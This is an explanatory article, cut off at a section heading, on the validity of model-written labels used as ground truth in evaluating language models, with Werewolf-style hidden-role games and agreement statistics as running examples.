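# Using one language model's labels as ground truth for evaluating another

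## What model-written labels are and how they come to serve as ground truth

A model-written label is a category that a large language model assigns to a piece of recorded material, such as "political" for a tweet or "lying" for a speaker. Researchers often use these labels as ground truth when testing other language models, counting an answer as correct only when it matches the label. The method is cheap and can handle more material than a team of people could read. But the label is itself a model's guess, and when it is wrong, a tested model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

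The hidden-role game Werewolf provides a convenient example. In a common seven-player form, two players are secretly wolves and the other five belong to the village. The wolves know each other and kill someone each night, and each day the survivors talk and vote one player out. Suppose a research team logs every message, vote, role and night action in a game. The team gives this log to a capable language model, the annotator model, and asks it for each turn whether player A suspects player B, meaning that A believes B is deceiving A or is on the other side. The team then shows a second model, the evaluated model, the game up to each turn and asks it the same question. The evaluated model's score is the share of turns on which its answer matches the annotator model's label.

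Suspicion is a hidden state, meaning a fact about a participant that the log does not contain. The log contains what A said and how A voted, but not what A believed.

In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used labels written by Gemini-2.5-Pro to test twelve models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro itself. They took filmed games of a short Werewolf variant, recorded by hand what each player did in the night phase, and gave Gemini-2.5-Pro the transcripts, roles, night actions and votes. It labelled 2,360 utterances as true, false or neutral, based on what the speaker knew at the time. The twelve models then had to predict those labels without seeing the roles, night actions or votes. On the games between novices, Gemini-2.5-Pro matched 68.6% of its own labels, compared with 76.4% for the best model, though it had much less information when predicting the labels than when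 writing them.

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies less on model-written labels. Claude Opus 4.6 read 200 games that language models had played and marked the daytime messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright, 1,224 in all. Forty model configurations then reported their beliefs about the accuser and the accused before each marked message, and how far the message shifted those beliefs. The study used the marks only to choose where to measure beliefs, and did not score the models on predicting the marks. The marks also cover only suspicion that players voiced, which is easier to find in a log than suspicion they held.

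### Why researchers use them

The first reason to use model-written labels is cost. Seven players make 42 ordered pairs, since A's view of B and B's view of A are separate questions. A 40-turn game therefore involves up to 1,680 questions, and 200 games involve up to 336,000. A person who spent thirty seconds on each would need 2,800 hours. Kang and colleagues got their 2,360 labels in roughly six hours for about $50, or about two cents each. At that price, 336,000 labels would cost about $7,000.

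Long transcripts are also hard for people to label. To say what A believes at turn 31, a reader has to remember who claimed which role, who voted for whom, and what A could have known of the night's events. People tire of this and lose track. A model can take in the whole transcript with each question, but it may still lose track of these details.

The last reason is that nobody recorded the answer, so the demand for model-written labels is strongest where there is least to check them against. If the log stated whom A suspected, a short program could look it up and no annotator would be needed.

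### Labelling a dataset and judging answers

In the Werewolf arrangement, the annotator model labels the data once, before any evaluated model has answered. Its mistakes are fixed in the dataset, so they are the same for every evaluated model, and anyone with access to the data can look for them.

Many evaluations instead use a judge model, which reads each answer as it arrives and scores it or picks the better of two. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the verdict. The judgement is point-wise if there is one candidate and a comparison if there are more. Features of an answer such as its length or its position in the prompt can bias the judge, but they can't affect labels written in advance.

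In both cases, the score measures agreement with the model that wrote the labels, so it reflects correctness only to the extent that those labels are right.

### Where the practice came from

Researchers first used language models as a cheap way to make training data. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) describes an early study in which data labelled by GPT-3 worked as well as human-labelled data for several language tasks, at a fraction of the cost. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) included a preliminary comparison on one standard task, in which ChatGPT performed about as well as GPT-3 and cost less to run.

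ChatGPT's release in November 2022 led to a series of such comparisons. In the best known, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli gave gpt-3.5-turbo the same written instructions as trained research assistants and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The model classified 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. Measured against the research assistants' labels, it was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. Each of its labels cost under $0.003, about thirty times cheaper than a crowd worker's. The accuracy figures cover only texts on which both research assistants agreed, however, so they leave out the cases that people found hard.

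Other studies had similar results. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists one in which GPT-4 beat human annotators at labelling political tweets, and another in which GPT-3.5, prompted with explanations of worked examples, beat crowd workers on one task and matched them on two others. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* reviews papers that gave early warnings. One cautioned that ChatGPT gave inconsistent labels when asked again. Another found that results varied so much by dataset and task that it recommended validating the model again for each task.

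In these studies the models labelled texts such as tweets and news. In 2023 Zheng, Chiang and colleagues systematically studied using models to judge other models' answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and gave the the practice its lasting name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They argued that human ratings of chatbots are very slow and expensive to collect. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and compared GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of answers with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two human voters.

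That comparison did much to win acceptance for model judges, but the 85% excludes ties and cases in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. With those cases included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. GPT-4 still matches human judgments about as well as another person does, but both rates are modest. Because people disagreed with each other more than a third of the time, "as good as a person" is a lower standard than the 85% suggests.

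The role has since widened. Li and colleagues describe models that grade other models' output and also supply their training signal and filter their training data.

### Repeatable labels and correct labels

Two terms from the social sciences describe different aspects of label quality. Reliability is how far the labels stay the same when someone repeats the labelling or another annotator does it. Validity is how far they capture the state they are meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by the kind of error that damages each, random error for reliability and systematic error for validity.

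Suppose that A and B are both wolves. On the second day A announces, "I think B is a wolf," hoping that the village will trust a player who accused B. A knows that B is an ally, so A does not suspect B in the sense defined above. An annotator model that takes the sentence at face value will label it "suspects", perhaps in ten runs out of ten. The label is reliable but wrong, and more runs will not expose the mistake.

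A model can label consistently without labeling accurately. In Gilardi and colleagues' study, two runs of ChatGPT at a low temperature, the parameter that controls how random a model's output is, gave the same label 97% of the time on average, while two trained research assistants agreed 79% of the time. Yet when ChatGPT had to decide whether tweets from 2023 were about content moderation, it was right only 59% of the time, with two options to choose from. The researchers attributed this to tweets about the suspension of particular users, which the model misclassified because the prompt contained no examples of them. A gap in the instructions produces the same error on every run. Zheng and colleagues drew the same distinction when they added worked examples to GPT-4's prompt. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped rose from 65% to 77.5%, but they did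 not interpret this as a gain in accuracy.

### Four assumptions behind the practice

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the field has focused on reliability and largely assumed validity. Their position paper reviews other people's findings and adds no new experiments, and they acknowledge that their survey of the literature is selective. The paper is useful because it names four assumptions that usually go unstated.

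The first is that a model can act as a proxy for human judgement. Researchers normally defend this by showing that the model's scores correlate with human ones, but that helps only if the human scores are reliable, and often they aren't. For one widely used set of human-rated summaries, three papers that tested model judges on "fluency" used three different instructions, one of which didn't define the word. The problem is worse in Werewolf, because a person reading the log is also guessing what A believed.

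The next assumption is that models are capable evaluators. The paper cites evidence that models drift from the criteria in their instructions towards their own interpretation of them, and that they conflate separate criteria. An annotator model might similarly treat "A dislikes B" or "A voted against B" as "A suspects B". A model's explanations offer little protection against such errors, because they tend to sound plausible whether or not the verdict is right.

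The remaining two assumptions are that model judgement scales and that it saves money. The objections to these are mostly about side effects. Scaling up brings models into every stage of the pipeline, so related models write the training data, set the test and mark the answers, and there is evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family. The authors accept that models are generally cheaper than people, but object that using them displaces annotators and consumes energy and water. For someone deciding whether to believe a set of Werewolf labels, the first two assumptions matter most, because producing labels cheaply at scale doesn't make them more accurate.

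### Measuring agreement

To find out how good the labels are, a team has to check some of them against a reference it has chosen. For example, a human reader and the annotator model might both label the same 100 moments from a Werewolf game, with the human's labels as the reference for now.

| | Human: suspects | Human: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: suspects | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Model: does not | 8 | 60 | 68 |
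| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The human and the model agree on 22 + 60 = 82 moments, so raw agreement is 82%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model finds. The human saw suspicion at 30 moments, and the model caught 22 of them, or 73%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model correctly labels as such, which is 60 of 70, or 86%. The two measures should be considered together because a model can raise its sensitivity at the expense of specificity by answering "suspects" more often, or do the reverse by answering it less often.

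Raw agreement flatters, since two annotators who guessed would still coincide quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The human says "suspects" 30% of the time and the model 32%. If each labelled at random at those rates, both would say "suspects" on 0.30 × 0.32 = 9.6% of moments and both would say "does not" on 0.70 × 0.68 = 47.6%, which makes 57.2% agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the pair actually fills:

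κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.82 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is symmetric between the two annotators, so it doesn't show which of them erred or in which direction. If the 8 and the 10 in the table were swapped, kappa would stay the same but sensitivity would drop to 69%.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare states. Suppose that A suspects B at only 5% of moments. A model that always answers "does not" agrees with the human 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. Sensitivity is also zero. In the novice games in the published dataset of Kang and colleagues, always answering "neutral" matches 84.5% of the labels, more than any of the twelve models did, but identifies no lies. Kang and colleagues report this baseline and, because of it, give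 several measures besides accuracy.

An annotator of the same skill gets different agreement scores when the state is rare. If a model with the 73% sensitivity and 86% specificity from the table labels 1,000 moments, of which 50 involve real suspicion, it finds about 37 of the 50 and wrongly marks about 136 others. Raw agreement rises to 85%, but kappa falls to 0.27, and only about one in five "suspects" labels is correct. A reader can therefore learn little from an agreement figure without knowing how common the state was in the sample.

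Kappa in this form handles two annotators who have both labelled every item. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, allows any number of annotators and missing labels, so it suits projects where each human reader covers only some of the games. To calculate it, one divides the amount the annotators differ on the same items by the amount they would differ if all their labels were assigned to items at random, then subtracts the result from 1. If the labels are on a graded scale of suspicion, alpha can also count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

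Published checks are often less thorough than these tools allow. Yang and colleagues had two authors independently relabel 150 messages, and Claude's labels matched their consensus on 144, or 96%. If all 150 were messages that Claude had marked, the check can reveal false alarms but not suspicions that Claude missed. Kang and colleagues report 96.6% agreement on a fifth of the novice games, after people had checked and revised the model's labels. That procedure makes it easy for reviewers to leave a doubtful label unchanged. In the October 2025 version, they had checked only 5% of the data and found 87.8% agreement, which, like the other figures, is a raw percentage.

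Even a high kappa would not show that the labels are right, because the human and the annotator model may both take the wolf's speech at face value. If the evaluated model does the same, it earns a point for the error, while a better model that recognizes the bluff loses one. Anyone who relies on model-written labels therefore has to check whether the labels are right and, where they are wrong, whether the evaluated model makes the same mistakes.

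## Choosing what a label of a hidden state is checked against

People use a label such as "A suspects B" for at least four claims: that B is a wolf, that A believes B is a wolf, that A says so, or that someone reading the transcript finds B suspicious. Each claim needs its own reference, because a label that is correct for one can be wrong for another.

Suppose B is a wolf and A is an ordinary villager. By turn 23, A has privately settled on C as the most likely wolf and trusts B. But other players have accused A of protecting B, so A says, "I have my doubts about B too." Someone who reads the transcript up to that point without seeing the roles finds B's speeches calm and consistent.

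| Question about turn 23 | Answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Is B a wolf? | Yes | B's role in the log |
| Does A believe that B is a wolf? | No | A's private report, if there is one |
| Does A voice suspicion of B? | Yes | A's message |
| Does a reader find B suspicious? | No | The reader's answer |

An annotator model that writes "suspects" here is right about B's role and A's words but wrong about A's belief. A loosely worded instruction such as "Is B suspicious at this point?" makes this mistake more likely, because it could mean any of the four questions. "Does A believe at turn 23 that B is a wolf?" avoids the ambiguity.

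Readers also need precise questions, because they can give either their own impression of B or their judgement of what A thinks of B, and the two may differ. Only the second is relevant to A's belief.

### Logged facts

Roles, votes and night actions need no interpretation and cover the whole game without extra work. They establish who is a wolf. They also establish some beliefs, such as whether one wolf believes another player is a wolf, because the wolves know each other.

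The log is a poor guide to what villagers believe. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) describes a test bed in which language models play all the parts in Mafia, a game closely related to Werewolf. After each public message, the software privately asks every living player questions such as which role each of the others has. In 30 games between DeepSeek models, players outside the Mafia answered "unknown" to 91.6% of the role questions in the first round. Of their 842 answers about players who were in the Mafia, 13 were correct, compared with 125 of 200 in the second round. A team that used the label "suspects" whenever the target was in the Mafia would have mislabelled almost all of those first-round cases.

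Confident players were also often wrong. Karpov and colleagues collected 722 role guesses that players gave with a confidence of 80 to 100, and 279 of those guesses were wrong. Scoring a model against the actual roles therefore tests whether it can find the Mafia, and a model that correctly reports a villager's mistaken belief would score badly.

### Reports during the game

The most direct way to learn what A believes is to ask A at the time. A's answer can include thoughts that A kept out of the conversation, and A can't yet know how the game ends.

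Peskov and colleagues used this approach in 2020 for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private messages and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In twelve games, senders marked whether each of their messages contained a lie, and receivers marked the ones they thought were lies. A message can therefore have separate labels for the sender's intention and the receiver's suspicion. Receivers left many messages unmarked, which does not necessarily mean they believed them.

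Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 marked lies in the 17,289 messages, or about 5%. The marks distinguish lies from promises made in good faith and later broken. The logged moves can't, because a player who promises support and then has second thoughts makes the same moves as one who lied. The marks also show how inaccurate a model's judgments can be. When Wongkamjan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to judge messages from their text and the state of the board, it called nearly half of them deceptive.

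For *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) had people play Avalon, in which four good players try to complete a series of quests that two evil players secretly sabotage. One of the good players, Merlin, knows who is evil, and the evil side can still win a game it would otherwise lose by identifying Merlin. Thirty people played 20 games in various groups of six and wrote 2,384 messages. During play, the participants recorded their beliefs about the others' roles and labelled the persuasion strategy behind each of their own messages.

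These records show why timing matters. In the six test games, the evil players correctly identified Merlin at some point 67% of the time, but their final answer was right only 50% of the time. A questionnaire at the end would have missed some correct beliefs that players had held and then dropped, although six games are too few for precise rates.

Asking people questions interrupts them, and a question about B may make them suspect B. Karpov and colleagues avoided this with model players by putting each question to a copy of the player's conversation, so the player that continues the game never sees the question or the answer. They also ran 120 games with questions and 120 without. The Mafia won 84 of the games with questions and 89 of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

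Privacy doesn't make the answers stable, though. Karpov and colleagues saved nine moments from their games, asked for the player's top suspect five times at each, and compared the answers in pairs. The answers differed in 42 of 90 pairs, all from introductions and night phases, and matched in all 30 pairs from discussions and votes. During introductions players have almost no evidence, yet the question requires them to rank everyone. The most likely explanation is that they had no settled suspicion and the question forced them to name a suspect. A questionnaire should let participants answer that they have no view yet.

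The wording of the question can also change whether a label counts as correct. In one game, a player named Bailey moved Gray to the top of its list of suspects. When asked separately about roles, Bailey still called Gray a villager, though its confidence fell from 80 to 75. The label "Bailey suspects Gray" would therefore be correct if checked against the suspect list but wrong if checked against the answer about roles.

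Participants are also unreliable reporters of each other's states. Karpov and colleagues formed 5,301 pairs in which A predicted B's attitude to A while B reported what role it thought A had. A predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but B's reports counted as suspicion only 420 times, a ratio of 2.63. In two other batches of games, the ratios were 1.53 and 1.62. Some of the gap may come from the definition, since B counted as suspicious only if it named A as Mafia with a confidence of at least 50, and milder doubts counted as neutral. The agents still overestimated how often others suspected them by that measure, so a label of B's suspicion is better checked against B's report than against A's prediction.

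### Reports after the game

A report after the game doesn't interrupt play and can cover every turn, but the participant now knows how things turned out. In *InMind*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected reports both during and after play, which makes the difference easy to see. They chose one subject from 73 experienced Avalon players and recorded 30 games. The subject played in 25 and watched the other five while reasoning from another player's seat. At the end of each round, the subject wrote a short "strategy trace" with current suspicions and plans, for a total of 160 traces. After each game, with the roles revealed, the subject wrote a reflection.

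In one of the annotation manual's example reflections, the writer recalls another player's vote in round 2 and adds, "I ignored it at the time, but now it feels very suspicious." An annotator who used that sentence to label round 2 would attribute to the writer a suspicion that the writer denies having had then. The traces avoid this problem because the subject wrote them before learning the roles.

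Three experts guided the subject during annotation, and reviewers then edited the text for clarity and consistency, so the traces aren't raw reports. In an example from the reviewers' manual, the edit adds two reasons to the statement that player 4 seems to be Merlin. The subject had to approve every edit, but people can approve a reason they didn't have in mind at the time. The traces also all come from one person, so they are weak evidence of how other players think.

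*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried to keep the coverage of reports given after a task while reducing their distortion. Fifty people worked in pairs on the Map Task, in which a guide describes a route by text chat and a follower draws it. The platform paused when the drawing was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and both people answered questions about what the team was trying to do, what their partner intended and why they were acting as they were. Right after the session, participants went through their own actions one by one and answered the same kinds of questions while viewing a screenshot and their nearest earlier answer. This produced labels for 2,987 actions, each from the person who performed it.

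To check these labels, Chen and colleagues measured how similar in meaning participants' earlier answers were to the explanations given afterwards. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.43 for a participant's own explanations and 0.33 for those other participants gave at the same stage of the task. The explanations therefore retained something specific to each participant. But participants could see their earlier answers while they wrote, which would produce some similarity even if they remembered nothing else.

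Chen and colleagues then had models use the actions and labels so far to predict the label a participant would give for the next turn. In sessions where the guide could watch the drawing, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's predictions matched followers' labels for the team's goal 75% of the time, but guides' labels only 48% of the time. Where the guide could not watch, the figures were 68% and 45%. The researchers suggest that a follower's thinking depends heavily on the guide's written instructions, while the guide plans routes and monitors the partner without writing much of it down. The 48% may reflect very little skill, because "clear on what to do" made up about 57% of team-goal labels in an average test session with a visible drawing, counting both roles together. A model that always gave that answer might have done as well or better.

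The task was prediction, which is harder than annotation because an annotator model can also read the turn in question. But if guides keep most of their planning to themselves, no annotator, human or model, can get it from a transcript. A participant's own report is hardest to replace for hidden states of this kind.

### A reader's judgement

When nobody asked the participants, the usual substitute is a person who reads the record. Readers can label old games and any number of turns. They are a suitable reference for public acts, such as whether A accuses B in a message, because the record contains everything they need. In Chen and colleagues' project, three people labelled what 180 actions did in the conversation, such as acknowledging or repairing a misunderstanding. Their agreement was 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for several annotators.

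People who label hidden states from text alone lack the same information that a model lacks. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested how much that matters. They used six dialogues (1,142 utterances) from a search task in which one person walks through a building while a remote director with a partly wrong map gives directions by voice. Two people and three models, working from the dialogue alone, noted after each utterance any change in what the searcher and the director each believed, wanted and had committed to, and in what each thought the other believed. Two people produced the "truth" labels by annotating the same dialogues with video from the searcher's head camera and a view of the director's map.

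A language model then compared each set of annotations with the video-based set and counted the contradictions, omissions, and unsupported additions.

| Annotator, using dialogue alone | Contradictions per utterance | Omissions | Unsupported additions | All discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| o3-mini | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Gemma | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 1.11 |
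| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.32 | 2.97 |

Each rate is the published count for that type divided by the number of utterances. The last column includes a fourth type, false beliefs, which was rare. Totals can exceed 1 because each utterance had nine fields to fill in.

On these numbers, people did worse than two of the models, but each model judged its own annotations, while Claude judged the people's. When the researchers checked the first dialogue by hand, they found that 88% of the discrepancies o3-mini had flagged were real, but only 52% of those Claude had flagged in the people's work. Removing the false alarms from that dialogue puts the people first, with 98 errors, compared with 147 for Gemma, 155 for o3-mini and 383 for Claude. This correction covers only one dialogue and doesn't account for errors the judges missed, so the study is weak evidence for ranking people against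 models. It is good evidence that dialogue alone doesn't give people or models enough information, since even the people made 98 confirmed errors in 173 utterances.

The reference can also be wrong. Video shows where the searcher stood and what was in view, but the searcher may not have noticed a box in plain sight. Nobody asked the searcher or the director what they believed, so the "truth" in this study is the judgement of better-informed readers. Their extra information could lead them to assume a participant knew something that was evident only from the video.

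The same risk arises in Werewolf when a reader sees the roles. A reader who knows that B is a wolf may read suspicion into A's polite question to B. A reader who doesn't know will make different mistakes, and readers with the same information will disagree with each other. They agree only on how A comes across, and if A is a skilled bluffer, that may be exactly the impression A intended.

### Votes and other behaviour

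Votes are logged facts too, but researchers often use them as evidence of what a player believes. A wrong vote hurts the player, so votes may be more sincere than talk.

Karpov and colleagues compared each vote by a player outside the Mafia with the top suspect in that player's last private report. In the 30 DeepSeek games, 176 of 204 votes (86%) matched, while choosing a living target at random would have matched 23.5%. The players never saw their private answers, so they weren't voting to stay consistent with them. The reports therefore help predict what the players do next, which is good evidence that they aren't just noise.

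Agreement between votes and reports doesn't show that the reports were correct about anyone's role. In 74 games between GPT-4o-mini players, 452 of 456 votes matched the last report, but the second-round reports identified only 30% of Mafia roles. In ten further games with DeepSeek models, the second-round reports identified 65% of Mafia roles, but only 28 of 47 votes matched the last report.

A match between the reported suspect and the vote also doesn't show that a belief produced the vote. Both come from the same model reading almost the same conversation. If that model tends to name whoever was accused most recently, the two answers will match whether or not it has formed any view of that player. A top suspect is also only the most suspicious player available. For example, Bailey voted for Gray after calling Gray a villager.

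A mismatch between a reported belief and a vote is just as hard to interpret. Gray reported that Logan was in the Mafia and Bailey was a villager, then voted for Bailey. That could be an error, a change of mind or a poor link between report and action. A human player might do the same on purpose, because the village was unwilling to vote out Logan. Wolves vote to protect their team, so their votes reveal even less about whom they believe to be a wolf. Each player also votes only once per day, and a vote doesn't show what A believed twenty turns earlier.

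### Is a self-report the truth or only evidence?

Researchers who treat self-reports as ground truth have a serious argument. No one else has access to a participant's private thoughts, so an outsider who overrules the participant's report needs a better source, and usually there is none. For some states, the participant's report is nearly decisive. For example, whether a Diplomacy message was a lie depends on what the sender meant, and the sender knows that. Chen and colleagues test models against their participants' annotations, which they call ground truth.

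Chen and colleagues acknowledge that participants' later reports are open to recall bias and to explanations made up after the event. Participants may also have reasons to mislead. For example, a player who is hiding a plan from the other players may not want to disclose it to the experimenter either. Karpov and colleagues raise a further doubt about their own data, which is that a language model's account of its view may not reflect the computation that produces its moves, and that the account changes with the wording of the question.

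In their study, the same question got different answers when it was repeated at a single saved moment, where the player's information was fixed. These answers can't all be the truth about one definite belief, so they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a report simply is the truth. A defender could reply that the player had only a vague leaning and each answer was a sample from it. That may well be right, but a researcher would then need several answers to estimate the leaning.

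Calling these reports "evidence" is therefore safer, though some are much stronger evidence than others. When a person says whether a message was a lie a few seconds after sending it, there is little reason to seek other evidence. A person's explanation of a move made an hour earlier and a model's single answer during introductions both deserve more doubt. A team can still score labels against reports if it describes the result as agreement with what participants reported and checks how stable the reports are.

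### Matching the reference to the claim

A team should choose its reference based on the claim it wants to make about its results. That claim will be about a fact, a person's state or an action, and the best reference is the most direct record, made at the time, of that fact, state or action.

| Claim about the evaluated model | Reference for the labels |
|---|---|
| It can work out who the wolves are | Logged roles |
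| It can tell whom A suspects at turn 23 | A's own report at or near turn 23 |
| It can tell when a player is lying | The speaker's mark on the message |
| It notices when players voice suspicion | Readers applying a written definition to the messages |
| It reads the game as an onlooker would | Readers who see only what the evaluated model sees |
| It can predict how A will vote | A's vote |

If the best reference doesn't exist, a team can use a weaker one, but it must also weaken its claim. Suppose the team has only old Werewolf logs and cannot question the players. Readers can judge whom player A seems to suspect, and the team can score the annotator model's labels against those judgements. The team may then say that the evaluated model recognises apparent suspicion. To say that it recognises what players really believe, the team would have to record some new games and ask the players.

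## Labelling hidden states from full records and partial human annotations

Once a team has chosen its reference, it still has to produce the labels. A typical Werewolf project has the full record of every game and a few hundred human annotations, perhaps because some players reported their suspicions in some of the games. The team wants an annotator model to label everything else. Before anyone writes instructions for the model, the team should hold out some of the human annotations to check how well the labelling worked.

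### Fixing the unit and defining the labels

Each label needs a holder, a target and a moment, such as A's suspicion of B just after turn 12. The moment has to distinguish before the turn from after it, because turn 12 may change A's mind. Karpov and colleagues index every private answer in their Mafia games by game, round, message number and player, so that a researcher can match each answer to exactly what that player had read.

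Labelling less often, such as once per day, would hide most of the changes in whom players suspect. Karpov and colleagues compared consecutive discussion messages wherever every living player had given a full ranking of suspects with a clear top suspect. The distribution of top suspects changed in 727 of 1,422 comparisons. In one game, four of six players switched their top suspect after a single message.

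Next come written definitions. For the running example, they might be:

- **Suspects:** at this moment, A believes that B is a wolf or is deceiving A.
- **Does not suspect:** A holds no such belief, either because A trusts B or because A has no view of B yet.
- **Cannot tell:** the material does not settle which of the other two labels applies.

"Cannot tell" describes the annotator's uncertainty, while "no view yet" describes A's. Without the "cannot tell" option, the model has to guess when it is unsure, and nobody can separate the guesses from the well-founded labels. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) prompts a model to check Avalon messages for false claims about the game. The prompt allows the verdict "uncertain" and asks for high, medium or low confidence. If a model answers "cannot tell" at 400 of 1,000 moments, an accuracy figure for the other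 600 covers only the easier part of the game, so the team should report the number of "cannot tell" answers along with the accuracy.

### How the full record leads to hindsight leakage

The full record helps an annotator model resolve references and detect lies. A statement such as "I still don't believe what he told us" is hard to interpret without the earlier turns. In a game of Werewolf, an annotator that knows A and B are both wolves can tell that A's accusation of B is insincere.

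But the full record also contains things that A did not know, such as other players' roles and everything that happened later. Hindsight leakage occurs when a label about one moment uses information that the participant did not yet have. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) defines this precisely for models that forecast past events as if they had not happened yet. For each claim c in a model's reasoning, τ(c) is the earliest time the public could have known c. The claim leaks if τ(c) is later than the date the model is supposed to be forecasting from. In Werewolf, players know different things, so τ(c) must be defined separately for each player. B knows B's role from the start, but A may not learn it until the game ends, so a label of A's belief at turn 12 leaks if it relies on B's role.

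Suppose A is a villager and B is a wolf. On the first day, A asks D at turn 8 and E at turn 10 whom they would vote for. At turn 12 A says, "B, you've been quiet. Who would you vote for?" When asked privately just after turn 12, A reports no opinion of B. B's answer to A is evasive, and the next day A votes against B.

| What the annotator model sees | Label for turn 12 | Reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
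| All roles and the whole game | Suspects | A notices the wolf's silence and presses B, then votes against B the next day |
| A's role and turns 1 to 12 | Does not suspect | A has already asked D and E the same question, and nothing singles out B |

The sentence is the same in both cases, but knowing that B is a wolf makes a routine question look pointed.

One of the two reasons behind the wrong label is worse than the other. B's role is irrelevant to what A believed at turn 12. A's vote is some evidence of that belief, since it is A's own act, but A had heard B's evasive answer before voting. Later behaviour can be fair evidence of an earlier belief if little has happened in between. The mistake is to assume that A already knew at turn 12 what A only learned afterwards.

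Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) use later behaviour in this limited way in *Beyond Survival*. They built multiple-choice questions from more than 80 televised Werewolf games. Each question concerns a decision by one of the games' best players and relies only on the rules, role claims, public events and speeches up to that moment. Annotators determined the correct answer from what the player said then or immediately afterwards, and from the player's next public action. The dataset also includes a recap after each match by the programme's host, who knows all the roles and explains the players' motives. Song and colleagues call such commentary an invaluable source of ground truth, but it is a risky source for beliefs held during play because the host explains those beliefs already knowing the outcome.

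Nobody seems to have measured how much hindsight distorts labels of suspicion, but fact-checking offers a rough comparison. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) compares a model's performance with all the retrieved evidence to its performance with only the evidence already published at the time. The full evidence raised macro-F1 by 6.3 points. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of real positives it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the categories.) At most 3.1 of those points came from hindsight. Much of the rest arose because the restricted view sometimes left the model with no evidence. A team that compares Werewolf labels made with and without the full record will face the same ambiguity, since removing the later turns removes useful context along with the hindsight.

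### Keeping later knowledge out

There is little reason to trust the easiest remedy, which is to tell the model to judge only by what A knew at the time. *TimeChara* (2024) tested models that were playing fictional characters at a fixed point in a story. In its opening example, a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions his future wife. A method designed to prevent such slips only reduced them. In the fact-checking study, telling the model to use only the supplied evidence widened the gap, because the supplied material included the later evidence. Models have improved since 2024, but deleting the later information is still safer than asking a model to ignore it.

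For each label, a program can delete everything after the chosen turn and every private event that A did not witness. It should keep A's own role and whatever A learned at night. This preserves most of the benefit of the full record for spotting lies. For example, to recognise that wolf A is bluffing about fellow wolf B, the annotator has to know that B is a wolf, and the shortened record includes this because A knows it. The annotator loses any later clarification, such as A explaining on day two that A had put the question at turn 12 to everybody.

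Cutting the record down to each player's view also takes more computation. A model can label a whole game in one reading of the full record, but each player's view at each turn is a different document, so a game with seven players and 40 turns can require up to 280 readings. And cutting the record can't remove what the annotator model remembers from its training data, which could matter for well-known games with published recordings.

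**Listing what each player knows.** The team can instead keep the full record and add a list of what each player knows at each moment, such as that A is a villager, has seen nobody else's role, and knows who died in the night. This works well for facts that a program can derive from the rules and the log. The annotator model can also still use later clarifications. But it still sees B's role, and it may not rely on the list.

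The model can label the same moments twice, once from the full record and once from the cut one. Suppose a team does this for 1,000 moments involving villagers, and the labels differ at 100. At 80 of these, the model found suspicion only with the full record, and 64 of the 80 concern a wolf. Each villager in a full seven-player game faces two wolves among six other players, so about a third of the extra suspicions would concern wolves if roles had no influence. The 80% share here strongly suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because villagers do come to suspect wolves for good reasons, and the full record may have revealed suspicion that the cut one hid. Someone should therefore read the disputed moments from the villager's point of view. The comparison also can't expose mistakes that the model makes both times.

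Cutting the record is the best default, because a program can verify that the forbidden material is gone. Adding a knowledge list to the cut record can help the model keep track of a long game. Labelling twice is most useful on a sample, to estimate how much the choice of view affects the labels.

When the players are models, a team can avoid most of this reconstruction by collecting judgements during play. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had each speaker privately state whether its message was deceptive, while the other players rated their suspicion from 0 to 1 using only what their roles allowed them to know. The software then combined each new rating with a running score, giving the new rating a weight of 0.7. If A's running suspicion of B is 0.2 and B's next message is rated 0.9, the running score becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A team that uses such scores as labels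 has to decide whether it wants A's reaction to the message (0.9) or A's accumulated view of B (0.69).

### Labelling statements by what the speaker knew

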